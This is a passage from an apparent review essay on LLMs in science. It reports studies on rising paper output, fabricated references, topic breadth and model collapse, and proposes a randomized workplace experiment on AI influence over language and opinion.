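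### More papers and a weaker signal

Scientists who start using LLMs also seem to publish more. Kusumegi and colleagues analysed about 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024 and compared authors' output before and after their first abstract with signs of LLM use. After that abstract, output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, a site for social science and law, relative to similar authors without such signs. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest gains, at 43% to 89%.

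Selection may explain some of this gain, since people may turn to an LLM because they already have several papers to write up. Kusumegi and colleagues accept that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity. If LLMs do increase output, the AI-assisted share of papers will exceed the share of authors who use LLMs. For example, if half of all authors adopted LLMs for everything they write and then produced 36% more papers, 58% of papers would be AI-assisted.

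The same study found that good writing has become a less reliable sign of good research. Longer words and sentences went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Review scores at ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

Readers have therefore lost a shortcut for judging papers, although it favoured native speakers. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors and reviewers to rely more on an author's reputation and institution. That would shift influence from newcomers to established scientists, rather than to AI.

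### References to papers that don't exist

LLMs sometimes invent references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers for a letter to *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers citing a nonexistent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, then to one in 277 in January and February 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers had not been corrected.

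CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 91% of the affected papers contained only one or two fabricated references. The researchers say the rise could also reflect more activity by paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in which journals the database covers.

A second audit tested the link with LLMs more directly. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from four collections of papers to real titles. Some references fail to match because of typos or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase in failed matches over the rate before LLMs. They estimate that these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

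The two audits give very different rates for the same biomedical archive. Topaz's figures imply that about 0.013% of references were fabricated at the end of 2025, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for August of that year, roughly 20 times as many. Topaz's team started with references that had a database identifier and applied strict filters, which would miss many fabricated references, so their figure of one paper in 277 is probably a minimum. Zhao's method could count some real but obscure works as fabricated if authors have begun to cite more of them.

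Fabricated references rise with LLM use. Across arXiv subfields, the correlation between estimated LLM use and the rate of fabricated references was 0.44, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation between subfields unexplained. Papers with stronger signs of LLM writing also had more fabricated references. Inexperienced authors could account for some of the link, since they may both use LLMs more and know the literature less well. Authors who cited fabricated works had published far fewer papers than comparable colleagues.

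The timing fits less well, because LLM writing spread through science in 2023 but invented references rose most steeply from mid-2024. Topaz's team attributes this lag to the months that papers spend in review. That can't be the full explanation, because the rise was also steepest from mid-2024 on preprint sites, where papers appear without that delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that by then people had begun using AI tools that find and insert references. If so, the damage depends more on which tasks people give to AI than on how much of the text it writes.

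An invented reference is better evidence than a marker word that authors have lost control of their text, because nobody can have read the cited paper and apparently none of the authors checked that it existed. Reviewers rarely catch the problem either. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85% of the invented references were still there after journal publication. This would be easy to correct, though, since a publisher's software could look up every reference before review.

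### The range of topics

The evidence for 2023 to 2025 suggests that LLMs have not narrowed the range of topics scientists study and may have widened it. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. Papers also became more evenly spread across topics.

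Scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI writing worked across more fields than similar colleagues, and the gap widened after 2022. But the gap already existed before ChatGPT, so part of it comes from differences between scientists who take up LLMs and those who don't. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopted LLMs also read a little more broadly, citing more books and slightly newer, less famous papers.

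Two studies that found narrowing examined different uses of AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, compared papers that used AI as a research method with papers that didn't. The papers that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, apparently because AI methods lead scientists to subjects with plenty of data. Most of the methods were older forms of machine learning, not LLMs. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents propose 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area and stayed closer to the existing literature.

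These results are compatible. Using an LLM to explain unfamiliar terms can help a biologist move into engineering, but using it to pick the next research question may keep the work close to what others have done. A measure of AI wording would count papers from both uses in the same way.

### Training on AI text

AI text can also influence people indirectly, by entering the training data of later models. The main fear is model collapse, in which models trained on AI output lose variety or quality over successive generations. If a phrase occurs in one document out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. If a model trained on a sample without the phrase then writes all the training text for its successor, the phrase is lost permanently. If people still write half of that text, the phrase can return. Variety is therefore most at risk when AI text replaces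 human text in the training data instead of adding to it.

Dolezal and colleagues argue that there is now enough AI text on new sites to make the decline of models trained on such text a practical risk rather than a theoretical one. But they note that most experiments feed a model its own output, and it is unclear whether the same decline occurs when the text comes from many different models. They add that later stages of training rely mostly on data made for the purpose, so AI text on the web would hardly affect those stages.

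Researchers had expected fresh human language to keep models varied, but Yakura and colleagues argue that people who talk like ChatGPT provide a less independent check. So far, ChatGPT's influence on speech covers a small set of words. The history of "delve" also suggests that the feedback loop between people and models is easy to break. Newer GPT models use the word much less, despite all the web pages that contain it. Anderson and colleagues trace such habits mainly to training on people's ratings of model answers.

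There is little evidence of collapse outside the laboratory. *Future of AI Models* (2025) reports that documents in large text collections have become steadily more alike. But it attributes the early increase in similarity to older software, such as translation programs, so text from LLMs can't be the only cause.

There is better evidence of a feedback loop with invented references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent works listed in Google Scholar because papers had cited them. These entries may mislead authors or AI tools that check whether a reference is real.

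### Telling AI influence from ordinary change

Anderson and colleagues propose following the same speakers for years while recording how much AI text they encounter and how their language changes. This would be much better than comparing podcasts, but people who choose to use AI a lot would still differ from those who don't, a problem that random assignment would solve.

Researchers could recruit 200 workplaces and, with everyone's consent, give some of them a writing assistant for a year and the rest none. The assistants would differ in harmless word choices and in which of two reasonable arguments they tend to mention first on each of several public issues. The researchers would record conversations and survey opinions every few months, including those of staff who never used an assistant. They could also vary the AI share directly by sending each workplace a newsletter in which an LLM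 had written none, a third or two-thirds of the articles, with the same facts in every version.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Language and opinions change equally everywhere, even without an assistant | Ordinary change, or AI influence from outside the workplace |
| People move towards their own assistant's words but not its arguments | AI changes style more than belief |
| Colleagues who never used the assistant move the same way | Influence spreads through human speech and writing |
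| Effects grow with the newsletter's AI share | The AI share is a useful warning sign |
| Opinions move, then return once people learn of the slant | People can still correct the influence |
| Opinions stay moved, although people say they don't want the change | People have lost some influence over their own views |

To get the last two results, the researchers would have to tell participants about the slant at the end of the year and survey them again some months later. Otherwise, the experiment would show that AI had changed people's minds, but not whether those changes could be reversed.
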